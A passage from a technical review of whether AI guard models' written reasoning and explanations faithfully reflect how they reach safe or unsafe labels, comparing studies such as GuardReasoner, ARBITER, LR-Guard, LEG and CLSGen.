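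The model's stated confidence helps a little in judging its explanation. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence in a label, its explanation raised the predictors' accuracy by 16.8 points, compared with 8.9 points at medium confidence and 2.9 at low. Across all 18 models, however, labels given with high confidence were no more likely to be correct. These results are also averages over groups, and an explanation given with high confidence can still mislead. A second run could also produce a different explanation, which is why Herrewijnen and colleagues argue against treating the output of a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

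Few people ask about a label they expected, so the cases in which people want an explanation may also differ from the ones in the test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found surprising responses to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to discover the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although it could return numbers larger than "max". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts.

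Karvonen and colleagues then gave predictors three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, but none helped them predict whether an edit would change behaviour of this kind. The tools are not self-explanations, so this doesn't overturn the positive results on medical and financial records. But it suggests that surprising behaviour is hard to explain, and that the average gain on routine cases could overstate the gain on cases that people dispute. These results may also not carry over to the latest models, because the models whose behaviour Karvonen and colleagues explained were older than those they used to make the predictions, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

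Suppose a guard model's justifications achieve a gain of 35% on 1,000 test prompts, and the user with the stuck process receives the justification about an attacker. We can't tell from the 35%, which was measured on other prompts, whether this justification is true. To find out, somebody has to change "kill" to "stop" in the user's prompt and run the guard model again.

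## Does reasoning written before a label determine the label?

Editing a prompt can show which of its words affect the label, but not whether the model's written reasoning affects it. A model that writes its reasoning first may still base the label on the prompt alone. Guard models are convenient for studying this because the label is a single word and researchers can train the same model with and without the reasoning.

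### Training a guard model to reason first

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, started from four public datasets of prompts and chatbot answers that had labels but no reasons. They gave GPT-4o each prompt, the answer and the correct labels, and told it to write the reasoning steps leading to those labels. This produced about 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps, or three to four steps each.

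Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce GPT-4o's steps followed by three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. In the second, Liu and colleagues had the model attempt each training example several times, with enough randomness for its reasoning to vary. If some attempts came out right and others wrong, they counted the example as hard. They then took one attempt of each kind and trained the model to prefer the correct one by minimising

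−α · log σ(A − B)

Here A measures how much more probable the correct attempt has become since the start of this stage, B measures the same for the wrong attempt, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight α is larger for examples the model got wrong more often.

Both stages treat the trace and the labels as one piece of text. They reward a trace that fits its label, whether the label follows from the trace or the model wrote the trace to suit a label it had already reached. GPT-4o certainly worked backwards, since it was given the labels. GuardReasoner may not, because it has to write its trace without being given them, and it could have learned to reason towards a label even from traces that were written to fit one.

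### Reading a policy at run time

GuardReasoner learned what counts as harmful from labelled examples. gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that OpenAI released in October 2025, instead receives a written policy from the developer along with the content. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a label. Developers can edit the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI also presents the reasoning as a way for developers "to understand how the model is reaching its decisions".

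OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), published the same day, is more cautious and warns that the traces can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret. OpenAI did not directly reward or penalize the reasoning text in training, so nothing directly discouraged traces from citing rules that aren't in the policy. In the stuck-process case, the trace might cite a clause 9 that doesn't exist.

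OpenAI's internal test applies several policies at once, and an answer counts as correct only if the label is right under every policy. A model with 86% accuracy on each of five policies would score only 47% if its errors were independent. The larger model scored 46.3%, the smaller model 43.6%, GPT-5 with thinking 43.2%, and a reasoning classifier that OpenAI uses only internally 52.2%. OpenAI observed that ordinary classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

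When the policy is supplied at run time, an auditor can easily delete clause 4, which forbids help with killing, and resubmit the prompt about the stuck process. If the label is still "unsafe", the model did not need clause 4 to reach it, even if the trace cites that clause. But a label can depend on the policy without depending on what the trace says about the policy. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that a guard model's reasons should be grounded in the policy and that its label should enforce those reasons.

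### Accuracy with and without reasoning

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained two copies of a small Llama model on GuardReasoner's training data. One learned to write the reasoning and then the labels. The other learned to write the labels alone, on the same schedule and from the same examples with only the reasoning removed. Na also trained LeanGuard, an encoder that reads the whole text in one pass and outputs labels without generating text.

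The scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the model flags. They range from 0 to 100, and each is an average over GuardReasoner's three tasks and over three training runs.

| Model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
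| LeanGuard | 395 million | not applicable | 82.90 |

The important comparison is the Llama row, where the difference is negligible. Na puts less weight on the T5 result, because that type of model may have trouble producing a label after writing a long text. LeanGuard's lead is also hard to interpret, since it starts from a newer and different kind of model. Its result does show that a classifier with no written reasoning can match GuardReasoner's 1-billion-parameter version, which scored 82.05, with about a hundredth of the computation. LeanGuard still scored 80.56 after Na deliberately corrupted 30% of its training labels.

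This contradicts GuardReasoner's comparison, in which training with reasoning raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score from 74.71 to 81.01. But the label-only models in that comparison look suspicious. Their scores fell as the models grew, from 74.71 to 72.74 and then to 67.48 for the largest. The smallest one scored 87.96 at recognising refusals when trained on one of the four datasets, but 68.10 when trained on all of them. More data and parameters don't normally lower scores this much, so something probably went wrong in the label-only training. If so, the comparison overstates what reasoning adds. Na's label-only model, built on the same base, supports that reading.

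A better control is to switch the reasoning on and off in a single model. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on examples, half with reasoning and half without. A marker in the prompt sets the mode. On standard safety tests, the model scored 84.6 with reasoning and 84.7 without. On tests with unfamiliar policies, such as a game in which violence is allowed, it scored 86.8 with reasoning and 85.5 without. That gain came entirely from one of the two policy tests, and the score on the other was slightly lower with reasoning, so this is at best weak evidence that reasoning helps with unfamiliar policies.

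It does fit Na's own prediction that reasoning should help with policies that take several steps to apply. It also fits a finding by Sreedhar and colleagues. Training on one-sentence traces instead of traces of about 15 sentences made no difference on the standard tests, but lowered scores on the unfamiliar policies by 2.4 points.

In the same experiment, the mixed model scored 84.7 on the standard tests with its reasoning switched off, compared with 83.2 for a model trained only on labels. Training on reasons seems to have improved the model's labels even when it wrote none, so the benefit of reasoning may not come only from writing it down.

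In *THINKGUARD*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model that gives its label first and a critique second. Larger models that had been shown the correct labels wrote the critiques used in training. ThinkGuard's average F1 over four tests was 74.8, compared with 72.3 for the same base model trained on labels alone. Training on reasons can evidently make a guard model more accurate, even when the reason it shows a user comes after the label and so had no effect on it.

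### Does stable output mean the reasoning is post hoc?

Na argues that GuardReasoner's traces may be post hoc, meaning that the model has in effect decided on a label before it reasons. Besides the equal accuracy, the evidence is that resampling the reasoning changed the majority label on only 5.08% of inputs, and that a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity) could predict the label early in the trace.

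Equal accuracy with and without written reasoning is weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't determine the label. If one person multiplies 17 by 6 on paper and another does it in their head, they will get the same answer, but the first person still used the paper. Likewise, the model that writes reasoning may depend on it, while the label-only model does equivalent work internally. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that anything in the written reasoning is false.

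Many labels can also change while average scores stay similar. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined whether chat models refuse or comply with a prompt, which is a related decision but not a guard model's label. With thinking, the outcome changed for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. No model consistently got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Thinking mostly made models more permissive or more strict. In a guard model, changes like these could cancel out in the F1 score.

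The resampling result looks more direct. Na's argument starts from a first-glance label, the one the model would give from the prompt alone. If the reasoning trace ends in that same label with probability at least 1 − ε, then it changes a wrong first-glance label with probability at most ε. Na takes the 5.08% as a measurement of ε.

But resampling only compares the labels that follow different traces, and never obtains the label the model would give before reasoning. Suppose the guard model would initially label the stuck-process prompt "unsafe", but in every trace it concludes that a process is a program and answers "safe". Resampling would give "safe" every time, so ε would appear to be zero even though the reasoning had always reversed the label. To measure ε, an experimenter would have to make the model give a label before it writes anything and compare that with the label it gives after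 reasoning.

Reasoning could make useful corrections even if the true ε were 5%, because ε is a share of all inputs. If first-glance labels were wrong on 15% of inputs, reasoning that changed 5% of the labels could correct a third of the errors.

A majority vote also hides some of the variation in labels. If 70% of traces for a prompt end in "unsafe", a majority vote over five traces will give that label about 84% of the time. A user, however, gets the label from a single trace. The prompts with unstable labels are likely to include many of the borderline prompts that people dispute.

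*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an even lower figure for a guard model that handles both text and images. Resampling its reasoning five times changed 2.5% of its labels on text. The paper argues that if the reasoning determined the label, disturbing the reasoning should change the label. That principle is sound, but resampling hardly disturbs the reasoning, because the same model given the same prompt will usually give the same argument in different words. If the model writes in all ten traces about the stuck process that clause 4 covers killing, we should expect ten "unsafe" labels whether it copies its label from the trace or ignores the trace.

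Many prompts are also easy. Sreedhar and colleagues ran one of their reasoning models four times on each training prompt, and it got 85% of the prompts right all four times.

Na's probe was trained on the model's internal state at the point where it gives the label, and then applied to earlier states. Its average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the trace and at the end. This shows that information related to the label is present early, but not that the final label comes from that information instead of from the text written in between. The probe could be responding to an alarming subject, which would be present from the start whatever the model later concluded. The average could also stay flat if confidence rose on some inputs and fell on others. Finally, 0.67 is not very high for a probe applied to the state from which the model is about to produce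 its label.

Another of Na's results is arguably evidence that the reasoning does determine the label. When Na set the threshold so that only 1% of harmless inputs raised a false alarm, LeanGuard still caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, while the reasoning model caught 10.1%. Na attributes this to the reasoning model's confidence scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and so rank borderline cases poorly. One would expect this clustering if the label repeats the trace's conclusion, because a trace that ends with "so this request is harmful" leaves little doubt about which label comes next.

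The evidence fits the post hoc account, but it also fits an account in which the label depends on the trace and the trace nearly always turns out the same way. Under either account, written reasoning doesn't improve accuracy on the standard tests enough to justify generating it. Na limits this claim to accuracy and robustness, and accepts that an operator may want a readable reason even if it changes nothing.

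### What editing the trace would add

Na did not edit or truncate any traces. Doing so would distinguish between the two accounts, because the experimenter could change the reasoning while keeping the prompt the same.

| Change to the trace | What a changed label would mean |
|---|---|
| Cut it short and ask for the label at once | The missing part affected the label |
| Reverse one step and let the model continue | The label depends on that step |
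| Substitute a trace written for another prompt | The trace can outweigh the prompt |
| Reword it without changing its meaning | The label is sensitive to wording, so the other results need caution |

When an experimenter edits one step of a trace, it is better to remove everything after that step and let the model write the rest. The stuck-process trace reads, "The user wants to kill something. Clause 4 covers killing. So the prompt is unsafe." If the experimenter changes the second sentence to "Clause 4 covers only people and animals" but keeps the last one, the model may just copy "unsafe" from it. If the last sentence is removed and the model now concludes "safe", the label depended on the trace's statement about clause 4. If the model writes "but the request is still unsafe", the original step probably did not affect the label, although the model might instead have detected a problem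 with the altered text.

An unchanged label is also hard to interpret because a model might use its trace when the trace is sensible and fall back on the prompt when somebody has tampered with it. Truncation partly avoids this problem, since the model wrote everything left in the trace.

Cahlik and colleagues flipped steps in their model's written reasoning on a classification task, and the result shows that a label can depend on that reasoning. But their model could barely do the task without written reasoning, whereas Na's results suggest that a guard model can do its job well without it.

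*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a more thorough method. It corrupts individual reasoning steps, uses paraphrases that keep the meaning, and tracks the model's internal states. The tasks involve syntax, logic and arithmetic, where a later step often can't be right unless an earlier one is. Results from such tasks may not apply to deciding whether a prompt is dangerous.

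The closest experiment on safety decisions is again in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* The researchers sampled eight traces for each prompt, cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, and had the model continue from each cut and from the full trace. Four guard models then voted on whether the final response was a refusal. If the outcome is already settled after 20% of the trace, the rest can't have decided it. The same procedure would work on GuardReasoner with little modification, and would be simpler because the experimenter could read the label directly.

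### Arguing for both labels first

GPT-4o wrote GuardReasoner's training traces to support a label it already had. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) objects that this teaches a model to defend a predetermined decision. The paper's guard model, ARBITER, first writes the best case that the prompt is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, and then a comparison of the two. It then chooses the stronger case, gives its label, and quotes any words that made the prompt unsafe.

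In the stuck process example, the argument for "safe" would be that "kill" means ending a program, and the argument for "unsafe" would be that the user wants to kill something. A model that has to write both arguments is at least less likely to overlook the harmless meaning. ARBITER wrongly flagged 4.8% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

ARBITER's base model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, wrote its own training traces without access to the correct labels, so some of its deliberations favored the wrong label. The training text still gave the correct label after these deliberations, so some examples show a label that contradicts the reasoning just before it, although an extra term in the training loss pushes the deliberation towards the correct label.

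The finished model does this as well. Two people checked 200 of its traces, and the deliberation agreed with the final label in only about 85% of them. In some of the remaining cases the deliberation may have reached no conclusion, since it is limited to 40 tokens, or about 30 words. Where it reached the opposite conclusion, the model must have based its label on something else. Even where the two agreed, the label may not have depended on the deliberation, because both could have come from the prompt. The named winner matched the label 99.5% of the time, so that one word predicts the label better than the argument before it does.

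ARBITER was more accurate than a version trained without reasoning (87.09 against 83.94 on one dataset). But ARBITER also used a different training loss, which gives the short label more weight relative to the long reasoning trace. With the ordinary loss, models that argued both sides did worse than models without reasoning in eight of nine comparisons. Islam and colleagues did not report results for a model trained with the new loss but without reasoning, so the gain could be due to the loss alone.

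They also tested the words that ARBITER cites by deleting all of them, which lowered the model's probability for "unsafe" by an average of 0.44 to 0.81, depending on the dataset. This is better evidence of what drove the label than the deliberation is, because it comes from changing the input. However, the test did not include a comparison with deleting random words. Deleting the cited words can also make a prompt harmless, as when "a bomb" is removed from "how to build a bomb". Any accurate guard model should then become less confident that the prompt is unsafe, regardless of who chose the words.

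### Rebuilding the reasoning on request

The same researchers then removed the written reasoning from the decision. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-Guard, a model that learned from ARBITER. In place of the text, LR-Guard adds 32 special slots after the prompt: eight for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and 16 for the deliberation. It processes all the slots in one pass and computes a hidden state for each, which is a list of numbers that later parts of the computation can use. The model then writes its label and the words it cites, which are modelled on the word labels of LEG, an earlier guard model.

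If somebody asks for the reasoning, a second set of trained weights turns the stored states into sentences. This happens after the decision, and the text does not affect it. Training had three goals: to bring the slots' states closer to ARBITER's at the matching stages, to make the model predict the correct labels, and to make the second set of weights reproduce ARBITER's text.

LR-Guard takes about half a second per prompt when handling one at a time, while ARBITER takes almost ten seconds, so LR-Guard is 19.4 times faster. It is still 3.5 times faster when the reasoning is rebuilt every time. LR-Guard was slightly more accurate than ARBITER on two of the three datasets the models had trained on, and slightly less accurate on the third.

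To test whether the slots affect the label, Islam and colleagues replaced the slots' states at every layer of the network with those from another prompt of similar length that LR-Guard had labelled correctly. They measured the probability of the original prompt's correct label before and after the replacement. The probability generally fell when the other prompt had the opposite label, and rose on average when it had the same label.

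Replacing the slots is an intervention, unlike resampling, and it shows that the slots influence the label. It is less clear what they contain. If the slots for a prompt about fraud held an argument about fraud, replacing it with an argument about weapons should make the model less sure, or at least no surer. An average rise in confidence suggests that the slots carry a general signal for "safe" or "unsafe" that works for any prompt. Because the experiment replaced all 32 slots together, it can't show whether the safe case, the unsafe case and the deliberation serve different functions.

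The experiment also provides no evidence about the rebuilt text. The evidence for that text is its similarity in meaning to ARBITER's, which averages 0.83 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is identical. But ARBITER's text is at best an account of how ARBITER reached its label. LR-Guard is a different model that skips the written reasoning, so even a perfect copy of ARBITER's trace could be a false description of what LR-Guard did. ARBITER's own deliberations also often failed to match its labels.

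High similarity can also hide the most important difference, which is the label the reasoning supports. "The prompt asks how to kill a process, so the safe reading is better supported" differs by only one word from the same sentence with "unsafe". One person compared 100 rebuilt traces with ARBITER's and judged that all three parts had kept their meaning in 72. The rebuilt deliberation agreed with LR-Guard's own label in 85 of the 100. A user who asked why LR-Guard had blocked a prompt could therefore receive an argument that the prompt was safe.

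The rebuilding step also has access to the whole prompt, and a competent language model can write a case for and against almost any prompt without using the slots. Islam and colleagues could check for this by replacing the slots, as before, and then rebuilding the text. If the label moves towards "safe" while the text still argues that the prompt is unsafe, the text comes from the prompt and not from the slots that moved the label.

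## Can synthetic explanations teach a classifier to justify its labels?

Most classification datasets, including the ones GuardReasoner was built from, contain labels but no reasons. To train a classifier to justify its labels, developers can pay people to write the missing reasons or have a language model generate them. Generated reasons used as training data are called synthetic explanations. A teacher model writes them, and a student model learns from them.

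### Explanations written by people

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had 6,325 crowdworkers write explanations for a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each worker highlighted the words that mattered and then wrote a sentence reusing at least half of them. Many used templates such as "Just because [entire first sentence] doesn't mean [entire second sentence]." The researchers sent 11% of the explanations back for rewriting. In a sample of 1,000 that they later graded, 9.6% were still wrong, including 19.6% of those for pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first.

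Learning from these explanations made almost no difference to label accuracy. A network that learned to label and explain together got 83.96% of labels right, compared with 84.01% for the same network without explanations. But in a sample of 100 test pairs, only 35% of the explanations that came with a correct label were correct. In a stricter design, one network writes an explanation and a second assigns the label from that explanation alone. This raised the share of correct explanations to 50%, or 64% with a better network, but lowered label accuracy by about two percentage points.

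Generated explanations are much cheaper than human ones and not always worse. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) gave four small classifiers an explanation with each input. On a sample of e-SNLI, explanations by GPT-4o mini raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and human explanations raised it by 29. On a set of health claims, the generated explanations helped more than the human ones. Because the classifiers received explanations during testing as well as training, these results show how useful explanations are as input, not whether a classifier can learn to write them.

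### Keeping the reasons that reach the right answer

A teacher model can write bad explanations, and checking them by hand would take almost as much work as writing them by hand. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a filter that avoids most of this work, and many later methods use it in some form. A language model reads about ten worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for every question in a dataset. The researchers keep the reasoning that ends in the correct answer, train the original model on it, and repeat the process with the improved model. When the model gets a question wrong, they tell it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. They leave this hint out of the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

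Training on synthetic explanations improved accuracy. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, correctly answered 72.5% of a set of five-option commonsense questions, compared with 60.0% after training on the answers alone.

But the filter checks only the answer. One question says that a squirrel ran up to its home and asks where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model wrote, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree". The answer is correct, so an explanation like this passes the filter.

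Keeping only the explanations that reach the correct label filters out less bad reasoning when there are fewer possible labels. Suppose 60% of a teacher's explanations are sound and always lead to the right label, while the other 40% are unsound and reach it only by chance. With five labels, a fifth of the unsound explanations pass the filter and make up 0.08/0.68, or about 12%, of what remains. With two labels, as in a guard model that chooses between safe and unsafe, half of them pass and make up 0.20/0.80, or 25%. Zelikman and colleagues warn that binary decisions produce many poor explanations, and they call filtering these out an open problem.

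The correct label for "How do I kill a stuck process on my server?" is safe. Suppose a teacher writes, "Clause 4 covers only people, and the prompt doesn't mention killing a person. Safe." The filter keeps this explanation because the label is right. But clause 4 also covers animals, so a student that learned the stated rule would wrongly allow "How do I poison a dog?"

### A probability and an explanation from one model

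*CLSGen* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the filter to medical classification. Its teacher, a small DeepSeek model, reads a document and writes an explanation and a label. Unlike GPT-4o in GuardReasoner, it doesn't receive the correct label. It gets up to five attempts, and the researchers keep the first explanation that has the right format and the right label. If all five fail, they drop the document.

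The student, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then learns to write the explanation followed by the label. At the same time, a small added network, the probability head, learns to output a probability. The training loss is the sum of the two tasks' losses. Yoon and colleagues included the writing task partly because a model trained on labels alone lost its ability to write coherently, producing strings like "Pom Pomuppy Pom Pom" after 13 passes through the data.

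They tested CLSGen on predicting from hospital discharge notes whether a patient will die within 30 or 90 days, and on CliniFact, where the task is to decide whether a research abstract supports a claim. In this table, AUROC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher probability than a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement.

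| | Death within 30 days | Death within 90 days | CliniFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, CLSGen | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.946 |
| AUROC, same Llama without training, ten votes | 0.746 | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| AUROC, simple network that writes nothing | 0.858 | 0.836 | 0.853 |
| Kappa, probability head and written label | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Explanations that argue against the written label | 0.03% | 0.18% | 4.8% |

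CLSGen ranks patients far better than the untrained Llama does, but on the 30-day task it only matches a simple network that produces no explanations. The comparison doesn't include a Llama trained only on labels, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed to the labels.

The last row comes from another language model, which read each explanation and inferred the label it supported. The explanations almost always support the label written after them. But the probability comes from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it has written any explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced it. The probability and the written label also disagree more than the high AUROC might suggest. If each flagged 100 of several thousand patients, a kappa of 0.61 would mean that they had only about 60 patients in common. For the other flagged patients, a doctor could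 see a high probability of death beside an explanation of why the patient will live, or the reverse.

The filter was also very uneven. In the development data, the teacher failed all five attempts for 138 of the 302 patients who died, but for only 101 of the 7,203 who survived. A teacher that wrote "the patient is stable and will live" under every note would pass for 96% of patients, so a correct label for a survivor is almost no evidence that the explanation is good. Retries weaken the filter further, because a teacher that tossed a coin for each label would get at least one of five attempts right 97% of the time.

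Yoon and colleagues point out that filtering some of the deaths out of the training data may be a good thing. If a healthy patient died in a car crash on the way home, nothing in the discharge note could have predicted it, and an explanation based on the note would only teach the student to invent warning signs. Their model found only about 15% of the deaths on the 30-day task, but the simple network found about as few, so the filter is probably not the main reason their model missed so many.

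### Asking why the prompt is safe and why it is unsafe

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, use a different filter for their guard model, LEG. They ask the teacher model, GPT-4o mini, why each training prompt is considered safe and, separately, why it is considered unsafe. One of the two questions always has a false premise, which the teacher may accept. They use the teacher's word labels only if it gives the correct label both times, which requires it to reject the false premise.

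The teacher answered "unsafe" to both questions for the prompt "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data". It listed "hack into" and "steal personal data" the first time, and "hack", "steal personal data" and "account" the second. LEG's training data marks the words in both lists, "hack" and "steal personal data", as unsafe. The procedure produced word labels for about two thirds of the prompts in the AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix datasets, and for 86% in ToxicChat. For the other prompts, LEG learns only the safe or unsafe label.

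This test is harder to pass than one that requires a single correct answer, because a teacher that agrees with whatever it is asked fails every time. But it still checks only the teacher's label, not its reasons. A teacher that flags every prompt containing the word "server" as unsafe would pass on every unsafe prompt about servers, and it would list "server" as a reason both times.

LEG has one encoder, which turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its context. One head combines these lists to label the prompt safe or unsafe, and another labels each word. Because the word labels depend on context, "kill" can be unsafe in "How to kill someone?" and safe in "How to kill a computer process?" The largest version has only 304 million parameters and takes about 15 milliseconds per prompt. Its scores below are F1 scores for detecting unsafe prompts or words.

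| | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, same encoder trained on labels only | 87.4 | 87.1 | 74.5 |
| Prompts, LEG | 87.5 | 87.7 | 78.6 |
| Words, LEG against GPT-4o mini's labels | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |
| Words, LEG against a human expert | 66.1 | 58.4 | 50.4 |
| Words, LEG trained on a jury's labels, against the expert | 52.1 | 40.6 | 26.7 |

Learning to mark words made little difference to prompt labels on two of the datasets and helped on the third. It helped more on unfamiliar data, raising the score from 61.2 to 70.0 for a model trained on AEGIS2.0 and tested on ToxicChat. The smaller 86-million-parameter version had mixed results, doing worse than its labels-only counterpart in four of nine comparisons.

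The effect on harmless prompts with alarming words, like the one about the stuck process, depended heavily on the training data. When trained on WildGuardMix, the large version raised false alarms on 1.6% of such prompts in XSTest with word labels and 6.4% without them. When trained on AEGIS2.0, it raised false alarms on 22% with word labels and 34% without them.

Islam and Surdeanu also compare LEG's word labels with those from SHAP, which scored 45.9, 39.9 and 21.5 against GPT-4o mini's labels. They conclude that attribution methods are less effective. But SHAP is designed to identify the words that drove a particular classifier's label, while LEG was trained to mark the words that GPT-4o mini would mark. If a classifier's label depends on an odd word, a correct attribution would lose points for marking it. The comparison therefore breaks Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against judging faithfulness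 by how good an explanation looks.

The human check was small, with one expert marking 50 prompts from each dataset. Agreement between the expert and the synthetic labels was moderate, with kappas of 0.54, 0.55 and 0.44. Many disagreements were over where a phrase ends, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone". LEG matched the expert better than GPT-4o mini did on two datasets and about equally on the third, so a student model doesn't necessarily repeat all of its teacher's mistakes. However, GPT-4o mini answered a single plain question in that comparison, while LEG learned from its answers to a pair of questions, which may have been better.

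The jury in the last row consisted of three small open models and marked a word as unsafe only if all three agreed. Training on its labels gave much worse results. The pair of questions may not be the cause, because the jury also used weaker models, and requiring all three to agree probably left many words unmarked.

To test faithfulness, Islam and Surdeanu masked the three words that LEG was most confident were unsafe. The F1 score for prompts fell from 87.8 to 37.8 on AEGIS2.0, but only from 88.0 to 77.7 on WildGuardMix. They take the drops as confirmation that the explanations are faithful. But the test has the same weaknesses as the similar one on ARBITER, including that it doesn't compare the results with masking random words. The WildGuardMix result also weakens their conclusion somewhat, because most of the unsafe prompts there must have kept their label without the words that supposedly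 explained it.

### Explaining a classifier that can't write

The student can also be a separate model that explains an existing classifier's labels. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) train GPT-2, a small language model, to write explanations for classifiers that take an image and some text and return only a label. GPT-2 receives the classifier's internal state in place of its first word, so it works from what the classifier computed.

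One of the datasets contains hateful memes but no human explanations, so GPT-4o wrote explanations using each meme's text, a caption of the picture and a list of things in it. Three people rated 200 of these explanations and judged 49% highly relevant to why the meme was offensive, 33% partly relevant and 18% not relevant, with only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.44). They then edited half of the explanations for offensive memes in the test set. The paper describes no such editing for the training set, so GPT-2 probably learned from many explanations that were irrelevant or only partly relevant.

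The researchers trained GPT-2 on an explanation only if the classifier had labelled the meme correctly. This makes sense, because an account of why a meme is offensive can't explain why a classifier called it harmless. For memes the classifier got wrong, GPT-2 learned only to match the classifier's label. It therefore never saw an example of how to explain a mistake, although mistakes are what people most often want explained.

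Training on the explanations alone taught GPT-2 to match the classifier's labels almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 99.0 on the memes for a classifier built on CLIP, a model that links images and text. But when Bandyopadhyay and colleagues altered the classifier's internal state just enough to change its label and gave GPT-2 the altered state, GPT-2 wrote usable text only 10% of the time. The full CAuSE method adds training losses that raised this to 50%. One of them copies internal values from one input's run into another's and penalises the explainer if its label doesn't change as the classifier's does.

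The paper combines usability and agreement in one score, which rose from 18.2 to 52.7. But when GPT-2 wrote usable text, agreement was 83.0 without the extra losses and 55.4 with them. Much of the improvement therefore came from handling unusual internal states. The score also depends only on the label that the text names, not on the reason it gives.

That omission matters because the reason can be wrong even when the label is right and the explanation matches it. The classifier labelled one antisemitic meme "offensive", and the explanation matched that label but described the meme as promoting stereotypes about Muslims. In another dataset, a classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed a storm, and CAuSE generated the explanation "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this exposes a shortcut in the classifier. It may, but testing this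 would require giving the classifier the same picture in colour.

### Whose reasons does the student learn?

The teachers for CLSGen and LEG write their explanations before the student's training begins, so those explanations can't describe why the student assigns its labels. In CAuSE, the classifier already exists, but GPT-4o writes about the meme without access to the classifier. Data like this can teach a model to give good reasons for a label, but it doesn't teach the model to report why it assigned that label.

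Suppose nearly all the unsafe prompts in a training set come from one online forum where people write in lower case. The student may learn to label lower-case prompts unsafe. The teacher's explanations mention killing, hacking and fraud but never lower case, so the student isn't trained to mention it. When a user types "how do i kill a stuck process on my server", the student labels it unsafe because of the missing capitals but writes, "The user asks how to kill (clause 4)."

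Real datasets contain cues like this. In the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI, words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to label the pairs and another to explain them, giving both only the second sentence. On the same 100 test pairs, the first got 66 labels right, but the second wrote only about seven correct explanations. They argue, correctly, that it is much harder to produce explanations than labels from superficial cues. A correct explanation is therefore decent evidence that the model can understand the pair, but the model could still take its label from the word "nobody".

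In *SCOTT* (2023), a method for training small models on a teacher's reasoning, the student writes its explanation before its answer. The method avoids teaching explanation as a side task, because explanations learned that way affect the decision no more than those written after the answer. The same objection applies to LEG's word labels and CLSGen's probability.

Students trained this way can give explanations that have little to do with their answers. *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (2024) measured how much a student's explanation helped another model guess the student's answer. For a student that had learned answering and explaining as separate tasks, the explanation raised accuracy by 6.6 points when ChatGPT was guessing and lowered it by 0.1 when GPT-4 was. For students that wrote their reasoning first, the gain was between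 29 and 41 points. These high figures are weak evidence of faithfulness, because the reasoning often includes the answer just before the student gives it. The low figures are stronger evidence that the explanations had little connection to the answers. In an example from *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023), a student gave the same explanation for two different labels until the researchers added a training loss that tied the explanation to the label.

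The best reply to these objections is that the label and the explanation come from the same network. If both depend on the same internal representation of the prompt, whatever shapes one will tend to shape the other. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) tested this on models that write both, based on Google's T5 language model. Adding noise to the input degraded labels and explanations together, and the parts of the input that mattered for one also tended to matter for the other. LEG offers some support too. Its word labels scored 79.6 on AEGIS2.0, compared with 69.5 for the same encoder trained on word labels alone, so the two tasks evidently share useful information.

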